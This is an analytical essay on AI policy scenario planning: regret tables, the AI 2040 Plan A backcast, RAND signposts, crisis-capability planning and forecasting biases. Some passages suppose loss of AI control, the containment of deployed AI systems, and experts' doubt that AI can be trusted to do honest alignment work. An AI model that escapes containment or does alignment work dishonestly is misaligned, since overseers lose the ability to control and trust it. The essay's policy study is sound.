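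The planner could have ruled out central licensing without calculating any regrets, because faster institutions scores higher in all three futures. That leaves faster institutions and broad access, and the choice between them depends mostly on the payoff of broad access under governance lag. If that payoff rose from 2 to 5 because defences worked fairly well without regulators, the two policies would tie, and at 6 broad access would win. A government unsure of its payoffs should therefore probably investigate this payoff first.

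Suppose instead that faster regulators would impose so many rules on small developers that faster institutions scored 3 rather than 6 under distributed empowerment. The largest regret for faster institutions would rise to 5, and the planner would choose central licensing, whose largest regret is 4, even though it isn't the best policy in any future. But if the planner then removed broad access from the list, the largest regrets would be 3 for central licensing and 2 for faster institutions, so the planner would switch back to faster institutions. Because a policy that nobody chooses can change the choice between the other two, planners should only include policies the government would seriously consider.

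The score of 2 for broad access should also be split into two scores, because governance lag can leave control of AI with very few actors or very many.

Stress tests are often most useful for improving a policy. Suppose the government kept broad access but delayed the open release of any dangerous model until defences were ready. If this lowered the payoff by one point in each of the first two columns and raised it to 6 under governance lag, the scores would be 6, 7 and 6. The largest regret would be 1, which is lower than for any of the three original policies.

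### Adding a shock

The Government Office for Science describes three types of shock: a policy that officials expect to work might fail, a trend they expect to continue might stop, or something they don't expect might happen. In its example of a failed policy, governments and leading labs have agreed on safety checks, but the checks don't work because nobody can test a general system in every possible use.

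That shock would badly weaken the improved policy, because the delay only helps if testers recognise a dangerous model before its release. If they missed one, the payoff under governance lag could fall back to 2, and the largest regret would be 5 again. Before adopting the policy, the government would need a plan for defending against a dangerous model whose release it had already allowed.

Shocks can also be good news. The office's example is unexpected universal support for industry safety standards. A country that had written its own rules assuming no such standards would exist might have to change them quickly to benefit.

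### Backcasting: AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is an unusually detailed plan for reaching a particular future. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A, the new scenario, describes what the group wants to happen instead. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in their announcement that it is a recommendation, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for.

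The goal is a flourishing world that has avoided an AI catastrophe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, AI research is public, and dozens of companies around the world have caught up with the frontier.

Before anyone builds superintelligence, people must know how to align it. Under this plan, AI systems as capable as top human experts would do most of the alignment research. That would take years, and companies would have to stop at that level of capability until it is done. Neither the United States nor China would stop unless it could check that the other had stopped too, so they need a deal with inspections, and inspectors need to know where the chips are.

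The table lists the main steps in order. It draws mainly on *Introducing Plan A* by Alexander (2026), who contributed some of the scenario's text.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 2029: The United States and China agree to avoid a race | Both fear losing control of AI, and China prefers a guaranteed tie to losing |
| They move their chips to data centres that the other side can inspect | Inspectors can trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and monitoring technology is ready in time |
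| Early 2030s: Companies train stronger AI under a shared limit that rises gradually | Security is good enough to stop anyone stealing the models |
| From 2033: Citizens receive a dividend as AI takes over most white-collar jobs | AI makes the economy grow by at least 10 percent a year |
| Mid-2030s: Development pauses, and AI systems work on alignment | People can contain these systems and get honest work out of them |
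| Around 2040: AI systems get the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows | People can tell that the systems really are aligned |

Plan A passes through something close to concentrated control on the way to this widely shared future, because two governments would control nearly all advanced chips for about a decade. It relies on open research and mutual inspection to keep either government from abusing its position.

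The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals fail the test of writing a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. The detail in Plan A makes it easier to check. For example, readers can estimate what would happen if China hid the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors can't trace. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If every tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 1.5 percent of the computing power would take about 26 times as long. Even at the low end, about 10 times as long, an explosion that normally takes 18 months would take nearly 15 years, which is long enough for the plan to finish. But a stolen model would let the project skip much of that time, so the plan depends heavily on security.

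The long pause is harder to defend. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that lasts only while each country has time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six if it cheated after two years. By month 19, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about month 32, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

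Gan's numbers are illustrative, so they are weak evidence about when a real agreement would fail. They are better evidence that it would need much cheaper monitoring or a much faster response to cheating. Plan A also lets Chinese companies catch up, but in Gan's model agreements between more equal rivals are harder to sustain.

A related problem arises if the deal collapses, because Plan A has countries building many new data centres for alignment research, and a government could quickly turn them over to a race. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* proposes building China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal ended, each owner would destroy its computers before its rival could seize them. That might work, but it requires a government to destroy an enormously valuable asset during a crisis. Larsen suggests exploring a version of the plan that limits computing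 power instead.

The politics may be the weakest part of the AI 2040 plan. Alexander explains that the plan assumes the American government makes good decisions, while other countries behave realistically. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms, are the ones the American government is most likely to reject. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan describes monitoring in great detail but has no real procedures for making decisions. Both objections seem right. On the second, inspectors can report a possible violation, but the parties still need a way to decide whether it is one.

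British guidance on backcasting recommends separating the steps a government controls from those it can only influence. Britain controls very little of Plan A, but it could fund the monitoring technology, which Alexander says would take a year or two to develop. That technology would also be useful for several rival plans on Larsen's list, including an indefinite halt and limits on each country's stock of chips. A British minister who thinks a deal between the United States and China is unlikely could still reasonably fund it.

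### Signposts and RAND's triggers

Any plan made in 2026 will need revising, and planners use signposts to decide when. Sarma and colleagues propose two examples in their April 2026 RAND report. If AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research, they say planners should reconsider scenarios in which advanced AI is still far off.

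AI has reached the software trigger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with its own drivers, file storage and installer. A human programmer would need much longer than several weeks to do the same work.

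AI is less impressive at everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. This fits Naam's argument that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. But Hong's result concerns AI's dependability, while the trigger requires only a demonstrated ability.

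To deal with this difference, Sarma and colleagues sensibly recommend basing security policy on what AI has shown it can do, and employment policy on observed effects such as lost jobs and changes in wages. A cybersecurity agency should therefore revise its assumptions now, while a labour ministry can wait for more evidence before paying for mass retraining. But the ministry needs to start preparing now, because new benefit systems take years to set up.

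It is unclear whether AI has reached the research trigger, since the best evidence measures speed rather than the share of work that AI has automated. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But people were involved throughout, and the experiment didn't compare working with AI to working without it.

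A speed-up can't easily be converted into the share of research that AI does. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half of it instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, but also if AI helped people do every task in half the time without fully automating any. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a share above or below 50 percent. AI companies could settle the question by publishing the share, and Sarma and colleagues want them to start measuring it in a standard way.

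They also warn against letting triggers set off a response automatically. AI has already reached several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional exams, without any dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what reaching a threshold means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A trigger that requires a government to reassess its plans is easier to defend than one that commits it to a particular law.

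Both RAND triggers concern the pace of AI progress. Progress is fast under both concentrated control and accelerating governance lag, so a planner can't use the triggers to tell which one the world is moving towards. For that, the planner would also have to track things like the leading developer's share of computing power, how far open-weight models trail closed ones and how old the rules in force are.

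### Planning for many crises at once

Governments often prepare for the crisis they consider most likely. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as Covid did. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* proposes that governments instead ask which abilities they would need in many different crises.

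The researchers sort each of their four classes of crisis along three yes-or-no axes, which gives eight combinations per class. For power concentration, the axes are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether they have legitimate authority and whether AI acts without human approval. The researchers aim to find crises that differ as much as possible, regardless of how likely they are.

They then pair actions with targets to get a list of 65 abilities, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each crisis, a rater asks whether each ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores how well the ability would work and how much harm it would do to others.

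A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. It might favour abilities that help in many crises without doing serious harm, or those that matter most in the worst ones. In the pilot, getting institutions to act and organising a joint international response ranked near the top under most rules. But under a rule that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis, getting institutions to act qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI qualified in 32 percent. A government that prepared only the most broadly useful abilities might therefore be well organised but unable to stop a crisis.

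The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 abilities, with at most two raters for each, so the exact ranking means little. But in some loss-of-control crises, 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable. If a larger study confirms this, a government that built half of them might get much less than half the benefit.

The approach is especially weak for the concentrated control archetype because raters assume the government acts in good faith, while in some versions of this archetype the government is the danger. The ability to shut down AI systems could stop a company from seizing control, but it could also help a president disable the systems that journalists and opponents rely on. Planners should therefore also ask who could abuse each ability and which court could stop them.

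The researchers deliberately don't say when to build each ability. Signposts can help planners decide, if they appear early enough. For example, a signpost that appears six months before a crisis is too late if an emergency team takes two years to recruit and train.

### Deciding inside a scenario

Unlike officials filling in a payoff table, participants in RAND's Day After exercises have to recommend a course of action to the American president while a crisis unfolds. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a two-turn scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, participants learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

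Participants didn't know whether to believe either claim. In a stress test, the planner specifies the future in which the policy is tested. Here participants had to work that out themselves, and they wanted the government to have much better ways of understanding frontier AI at home and abroad.

The exercise also showed why participants disagreed. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder Chinese AI. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. How much time participants thought they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Two officials could therefore agree on how well each policy would work in each scenario and still recommend opposite policies, because they disagreed about which scenario they were in.

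Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials trying to stop a rival from gaining concentrated control might weaken the checks that prevent such control at home, a danger that is easy to miss in a list of policies.

Six runs of one scenario can't show how a real administration would behave, and opening with a Chinese moonshot naturally makes people think about rivalry. But participants did want something a government could prepare in advance, a way to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage. A team that can do this is much easier to assemble before a company calls the White House than after.

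## Should archetypes carry probabilities?

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but a planner who wants the best result on average needs them, and they can change the choice. With the illustrative payoffs for the three AI policies, if concentrated control and distributed empowerment each have a 40 percent chance and accelerating governance lag has 20 percent, broad access has the highest expected payoff, at 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.4. If the three scenarios are equally likely, faster institutions has the highest expected payoff.

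| Policy | Expected payoff at 40%, 40% and 20% | Expected payoff at equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| Central licensing | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Broad access with defensive technology | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Faster institutions | 6.2 | 6.3 |

Two officials could therefore agree on every payoff and still recommend different policies. Even so, the best-known sets of AI scenarios come without probabilities.

### Why scenario writers leave them out

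The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it. It wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there, rather than about which path was more probable. The concern is reasonable, because a minister who read that a scenario had a 5 percent chance might skip it, even if it ended with people losing control of AI.

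The Government Office for Science excludes likelihoods from the scope of its 2026 report. It also distinguishes uncertainty from risk, and argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty. Probabilities would be hard to interpret anyway, because the report's scenarios are not mutually exclusive. If the world resembled Augmented Growth in 2028 and Take-Off in 2030, it would be unclear which scenario had come true.

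Exact profiles are also very improbable. Suppose each of a profile's six scores has a 50 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all six are right is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. With five such profiles, there is still about a 92 percent chance that none of them is exactly right. Even 50 percent is generous, because a random guess on a five-point axis is right only one time in five.

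Allowing for near misses doesn't help much, because only 1,220 of the 15,625 combinations (coincidentally also about 8 percent) are within one point of a British scenario on every axis.

Capability, adoption and labour displacement tend to rise together, so the weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. If getting the capability score right guaranteed the other two, a profile would need only four lucky guesses, and its chance would rise to about 6 percent. Five profiles would then cover 31 percent. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, makes the same general point that a detailed scenario need not be extremely unlikely if a few deep uncertainties determine most of the details. But scenario writers often cannot test whether they have found those uncertainties.

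### What readers do without them

Scenario writers can't entirely avoid judging likelihood. When the Centre for Future Generations removed combinations as implausible, it was judging them too unlikely to include. The Government Office for Science says in its key findings that it expects the market for frontier AI to remain highly concentrated. This counts against the Open Frontier scenario, though the office doesn't say so.

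Readers also supply their own probabilities. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns that people given low, middle and high scenarios tend to pick the middle one and treat it as a confident forecast. Many scenario developers therefore always provide an even number. The British set has five scenarios, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and a busy official could easily take the "continues" group as the official view.

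Equal odds depend on how the writers happened to divide up the future, so they are not a neutral alternative. AI progress has a 20 percent chance of taking off if each British scenario is equally likely, but a 33 percent chance if each of the three groups is. Splitting Take-Off into two scenarios would also raise its chance to a third, without any new evidence about AI.

An extreme scenario without a probability is easy to misuse. In 2002 a strategy office in the US Defense Department commissioned a study of how abrupt climate change might affect national security. The consultants described a plausible worst case, with 400 million migrants between 2010 and 2020, but did not estimate its likelihood. When the study became public in 2004, a British newspaper used it to criticise American climate policy, and the office had to explain that the study was only speculative. A stated probability might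 not have prevented the controversy, but readers could have checked the coverage against it.

Budgets are the most practical reason to want probabilities. A ministry with £100 million for AI preparedness has to decide how much to spend on market competition, defences against misuse and staff for regulators. If it refuses to discuss which futures are more likely, it will still have to divide the money, and nobody will be able to examine the assumptions behind the split.

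### The dispute over the climate panel's scenarios

Climate researchers argued in the early 2000s about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Emissions in 2100 were 5.2 billion tonnes of carbon in one scenario, B1, and 30 billion in another, A2. The report gave no probabilities, and it described uncertainty from factors researchers don't know to include as "in principle, non-quantifiable and irreducible".

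In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001), Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) disagreed, arguing in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Nakicenovic was lead author on the panel's scenario report.

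Many of those who wrote the report defended its main scenarios as "equally sound", but said this did not mean equally likely. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, considered this useless to a politician who has to weigh global warming against housing, security and clean water. He accepted that any single scenario has essentially zero probability, but thought the panel could have given odds for each broad storyline, even with low confidence. To show that odds matter, he argued that people aren't all working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid because they know the chance is about one in 100 million per year.

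The asteroid example shows why odds are useful, but not that experts can estimate them for a society. Asteroids have hit the Earth several times in the past 600 million years, so there is a record to count from. There is no comparable record of fossil-fuel economies choosing their energy systems, or of societies receiving transformative AI.

Schneider also asked his audiences whether the egalitarian B1 future was more probable than A1FI, a rich world that keeps burning fossil fuels. Out of thousands of people, no more than half a dozen thought so. This suggests that people already have opinions about likelihood and will rely on them if experts offer nothing better. It is weaker evidence about future emissions, because it was a show of hands in front of a speaker with strong views.

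That is roughly what happened. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many researchers who needed probabilities made them up, by counting scenarios or by treating every value in the range as equally likely. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) eventually published a subjective expert assessment, which reached the conclusion in its title, *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*.

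The American report concludes that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Probabilities are easiest to justify when a scenario mainly tracks one number over time, and hardest when it is a complex story. The panel had started from stories, but most users took only the emissions figures. The report also finds that stating likelihoods becomes more valuable as the audience grows, because the writers can't explain themselves to every reader.

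AI scenarios are complex stories, but the British set is meant for every government department. A sensible compromise would be for the Government Office for Science to give rough odds for its three paths of AI progress but not for its five full narratives. The three paths hardly overlap, and evidence about the near term bears on them directly. Sarma and colleagues also see value in near-term forecasts.

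### Broad regions and break-even odds

Probabilities make more sense for a broad region of futures than for an exact profile. *Global-Change Scenarios* suggests reading a scenario as a "thick slice" of the future, made up of every future that resembles that scenario more than it resembles any other in the set. On this reading, concentrated control includes any world closer to that archetype than to the others, whatever its exact scores.

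Because the archetypes can overlap, a planner then needs a rule for assigning a world that fits two of them to one or the other, or a fourth category for the overlap. The planner should also add a category for everything else, because the 40, 40 and 20 percent in the example leave no room for a future that nobody thought of.

Planners may not need precise odds even for these regions. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) proposes starting with a promising policy, finding the futures in which it does badly, and asking how likely those futures would have to be to justify abandoning it. Three years earlier, Nakicenovic had opposed guessing the most likely outcome, and this method lets people use probabilities without agreeing on a forecast.

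The method works well on the payoff table. Broad access beats faster institutions by 1 point under concentrated control and by 2 under distributed empowerment, and loses by 5 under governance lag. If the three probabilities are *c*, *d* and *g*, broad access has the higher expected payoff when:

*c* + 2*d* > 5*g*

If governance lag has less than about a 17 percent chance, broad access is the best option however the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures. Above about 29 percent, the best option is always faster institutions. Between those two values, the best option depends on that division.

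Planners can use probability ranges to judge whether they need more evidence before deciding. An official who puts governance lag at 35 percent and a colleague who puts it at 60 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose faster institutions. A range of 10 to 30 percent crosses both thresholds, so more evidence would be worth gathering.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still subjective, because analysts choose which models, ranges and policies to consider. Here, the thresholds depend on invented payoffs. If better defences raised the payoff of broad access under governance lag from 2 to 5, the thresholds would move to about 33 and 50 percent, and the official who said 35 percent would have to reconsider.

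### When the policy changes the odds

So far the odds have been the same whichever policy the government chose. But broad access might make governance lag more likely, because regulators would have more developers to follow. Suppose it raised the chance of lag from 20 to 30 percent and lowered the chances of the other two futures to 35 percent each. The expected payoff of broad access would fall from 6.4 to 5.85, below the 6.2 for faster institutions. A planner therefore needs conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each future given a particular policy.

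How much this matters depends on who is planning. *Global-Change Scenarios* observes that a small country's policies barely change global emissions, so the country can treat the global path as given. Britain similarly has little influence over the pace of AI progress, but it has much more over how its own hospitals and companies adopt AI. The American and Chinese governments can't treat even the pace as given.

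Ignoring the condition can also make an argument circular. A government might consider governance lag unlikely because it expects to hire good regulators, and then cut the money for hiring them because lag is unlikely. The British scenarios avoid this by assuming that the British government takes no new action. Any probabilities attached to the scenarios would have to rest on the same assumption, and officials would have to revise those probabilities for each policy they tested.

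### Will governance keep pace by 2027?

Schwab (2025), in *AGI Policy Readiness by 2027*, applies conditional probabilities to AI governance. The brief builds on the *AI 2027* scenario and asks whether policy will keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It proposes three archetypes:

- **Adaptive Governance.** Institutions respond rapidly after a crisis.
- **Structural Inertia.** Institutions lag and are fragmented.
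- **Bifurcated Governance.** Some regions choose precaution and others choose competition.

Conditional probabilities suit this question because Adaptive Governance depends on a crisis happening first. For illustration, suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a serious AI crisis by the end of 2027. Suppose also that governance has a 30 percent chance of keeping pace if the crisis happens and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is:

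0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, or 15 percent

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a crisis, and the chance of keeping pace is 30 percent if the crisis happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. (These numbers are not Schwab's.) The total chance of keeping pace is then 15 percent, so a reader who remembered only the 30 percent would be twice as optimistic as they should be. The total is also easy to misread. If the chance of a crisis doubled to 80 percent, the total would rise to 25 percent, but only because a disaster had become more likely.

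The archetypes fit this calculation less well. None of them covers governance that keeps pace without a crisis, although most governments would prefer that outcome. Even a rapid response may not keep pace. If AI capability doubles every four months, it will have doubled twice by the time a law takes effect eight months after a crisis.

The archetypes also overlap, since regions that choose opposite approaches are one form of fragmentation. Signs of all three appeared in 2026. Australia began planning stricter rules after the Medicare breach, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, and the White House relied on voluntary commitments while Europe kept a binding law. Someone who had given each archetype a probability in 2025 would have trouble saying which one was coming true.

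The short deadline is an advantage because planners will soon be able to compare estimates with events. To make that possible, they should attach the probabilities to narrower questions, such as whether the EU will have fined a developer of a general-purpose model under the AI Act by the end of 2027. Planners would learn little about governance as a whole from one answer, but a dozen such questions, covering several governments, would give them a much better idea of whose estimates to trust when the next budget is due.

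## Do archetypes improve judgement or distort it?

Experiments suggest that scenarios change people's decisions. It is much less clear that they help people judge the future accurately, and in some experiments they made forecasts worse. The experiments used ordinary scenarios about subjects other than AI, so planners have to work out how far each result applies to AI archetypes.

### Confidence and framing

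An executive might be 90 percent sure that the company's market share will be between 18 and 22 percent. If ranges like this turn out wrong half the time, the executive is overconfident. Scenario planning should help if imagining several futures leads people to give wider ranges.

In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) tested how using scenarios affected MBA students' forecasts about strategic issues they had chosen themselves. After using scenarios, the students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins. But the study had no control group, so they may have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question twice.

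A 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek did have a control group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had used scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that familiarity might explain the difference, because the MBA students knew more about their subjects. If so, the undergraduates are probably the better guide to AI, since many officials who use AI scenarios are new to the subject.

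Scenarios may also protect people from framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a minister might support a safeguard that stops 90 percent of attacks but reject one that lets 10 percent through. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. That is encouraging for officials who hear about AI mostly from companies and campaigners. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people may well rate themselves generously after an interesting exercise.

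### Effects on decisions

The best evidence about experienced planners comes from three workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran with American transport agencies. Participants, including chief executives, transport managers and government planners, used scenarios built from axes to judge real investments in infrastructure such as ports and railways over the next 30 years. A government would use AI archetypes in a fairly similar way.

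The experts gave their recommendations before seeing any scenario, again after working with one, and finally after discussing several. At one workshop they gave 285 pairs of opinions, each with one opinion from before the exercise and one from the end. Nearly 70 percent of these opinions changed, but average confidence barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. This stable average confidence contradicts both student experiments.

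Experts given a single scenario often shifted their opinions towards investments that suited it. When they changed their minds about such an investment, 63 percent of the changes were favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changes. The organisers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the experts' backgrounds are unlikely to explain the effect. The comparison is partly circular, though, because an investment counted as suitable if the experts' own group had just voted for it. Even so, a department that reads only the Take-Off scenario should expect its recommendations to lean towards policies that suit that scenario.

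The third workshop tested whether several scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose a strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, both before and after the exercise, making 351 choices each time.

| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1, least flexible: build specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Option 4, most flexible: set money aside for that kind of infrastructure | 7% | 11% |

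On average, each expert gave up the least flexible option for about two of the 13 kinds. Flexibility is valuable when AI could develop in several directions, so this is a useful effect. But the result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical tests treat the 351 choices as independent even though they came from only 27 people. The workshops also had no control groups, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect.

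*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), an experiment on managing a fishery, comes closer to showing that the scenarios themselves affect decisions. Participants had to recommend a strategy that met several goals under great uncertainty, using a decision tool based on either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies, which do well across the whole range of uncertainties, significantly more often. Stress tests are meant to have this effect, but it isn't always an improvement, because a robust strategy can do worse than one specialised for a forecast that turns out to be right. For AI, where forecasts of the same milestone have moved by decades, the robust choice is usually easier to defend.

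Scenarios may also help people abandon a strategy that has stopped working. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation had to change strategy to succeed. Those who analysed several scenarios found it easier to switch, mainly because they came to believe in a new strategy. The effect depended on how well they had done before. A ministry whose AI policy worked for chatbots may face a similar problem when companies start using agents.

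In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) studied four companies and found that participants moved towards more intuitive ways of making decisions. It is harder to say whether this effect is good or bad. Intuition is most reliable when people have seen many similar cases, which planners for the AI transition have not.

*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) reports that there were 23 ways of building scenarios at the last count and that researchers had tested few of them. Some scholars object that laboratories are too simple to show how real organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the world is complex but see no reason to avoid testing one part of the process for a specific effect. AI planners could easily copy the fishery experiment by giving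 some officials the three archetypes and others a forecast, then comparing how each group divided the same budget.

### How detailed stories inflate probabilities

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) distinguishes hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were the better forecasters, but scenarios confused them.

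Scenario consultants ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures than usual and then write full stories about what could cause each one, according to a passage by Tetlock quoted in Econlib (2006). Tetlock tried a similar exercise on some of his experts. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) describes one question, from around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, about whether Canada would break up. The experts' first probabilities added up to 1, as they should. They then gave probabilities to many detailed futures, which combined election results, the referendum, the economy and the level of hostility. These added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. Foxes probably did worst because they easily think of reasons why something might happen.

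Scaling the numbers back down doesn't solve the problem. In an invented example, a fox first puts the chance that Canada breaks up at 10 percent. The fox then gives 15 percent to each of five stories in which Canada breaks up and 25 percent to each of five in which it stays together. The total is 200 percent, so the fox halves every number. The chance of a break-up is now 37.5 percent, almost four times the first estimate, although the fox has learned nothing new about Canada. In Tetlock's exercise, foxes who adjusted their probabilities this way became no more accurate than hedgehogs.

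Given this result, planners will probably overestimate the probability of concentrated control if they split it into rule by a firm, by a state, by both together and by a coalition, and then estimate a probability for each. A simple safeguard is to write down a probability for the whole archetype first, then make the variants' probabilities add up to it.

Showing people two contrasting stories may not balance their judgement. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, describes two experiments in which people made forecasts after reading a scenario and then saw an opposing one. Their forecasts became more extreme, and they grew more confident in their original predictions. The review finds that scenarios improve accuracy only in some circumstances. *Why providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* argues that such pairs can also harm companies' demand forecasts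 and production decisions. A department that gives its officials one bleak AI scenario and one hopeful one therefore can't assume that they will settle on a sensible view in between.

### The conjunction fallacy and AI 2027

People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. For example, compare these two statements:

- By 2035, one company controls advanced AI.
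- By 2035, one company automates AI research, wins emergency powers during a cyberattack and controls advanced AI.

The longer statement can't be more likely, because every world that fits it also fits the shorter one. The chance of *A* and *B* together is the chance of *A* multiplied by the chance of *B* given *A*, which is never above 1. If the shorter statement has a 20 percent chance of being true, and the longer one is true in a quarter of those cases, the longer one has a 5 percent chance. Many readers will still find the longer statement more believable, because it explains how the company gained control.

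The effect grows with the length of the story. A story with 20 details, each 90 percent likely given the ones before it, has only a 12 percent chance of being right throughout. A reader who finds every step reasonable may still think the whole story is probable.

Schoemaker suggests that planners can use this fallacy to counter overconfidence. If managers give a future a 1 percent chance when the right figure is 10, a vivid story that raises their estimate to 8 improves their judgement. If they already give it 10 percent, a story that raises their estimate to 40 makes their judgement worse. Vivid stories therefore help most when people neglect a future and do the most harm when everyone already talks about it.

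*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known detailed story about AI. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to superhuman AI. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped everything and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Most scenario writers say they are not making predictions, but this team's stated goal was predictive accuracy. It also acknowledged that such a concrete story describes only one of many possible futures.

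Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as the team's expected date for AGI. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 17% | 42% |
| 2029 | 12% | 54% |
| Later or never | 46% | – |

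If no later year has more than a 12 percent chance, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive. But there is a 75 percent chance that it will not arrive by the end of 2027, and the median is 2029. A story needs dates, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice, but a reader who remembers only the title *AI 2027* will expect AGI too early. The 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, contrasts a future where superintelligence arrives in 2040 with one where nobody slows AI development and it arrives in 2030. A planner who took 2027 as a deadline would have had reason to lose trust in the forecasters, even though their forecast allowed for a later date.

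Kokotajlo and colleagues still make a good argument for detail. Concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right, and writing out the whole story made the team notice questions and connections it had missed. In a 2021 scenario, one of them foresaw broad controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The team chose these examples itself and admits that the scenario also got many things wrong. But readers can check such claims one by one, which they could not do with a vague warning that AI will be important.

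Readers can score *AI 2027*'s predictions about the pace of progress, the gap between rivals and the behaviour of governments separately, so it makes little sense to call the whole scenario a failure over one wrong detail. A planner who uses it as an example of concentrated control can also drop the dates and ask whether the same structure could appear in 2032.

### How the British and OECD sets have aged

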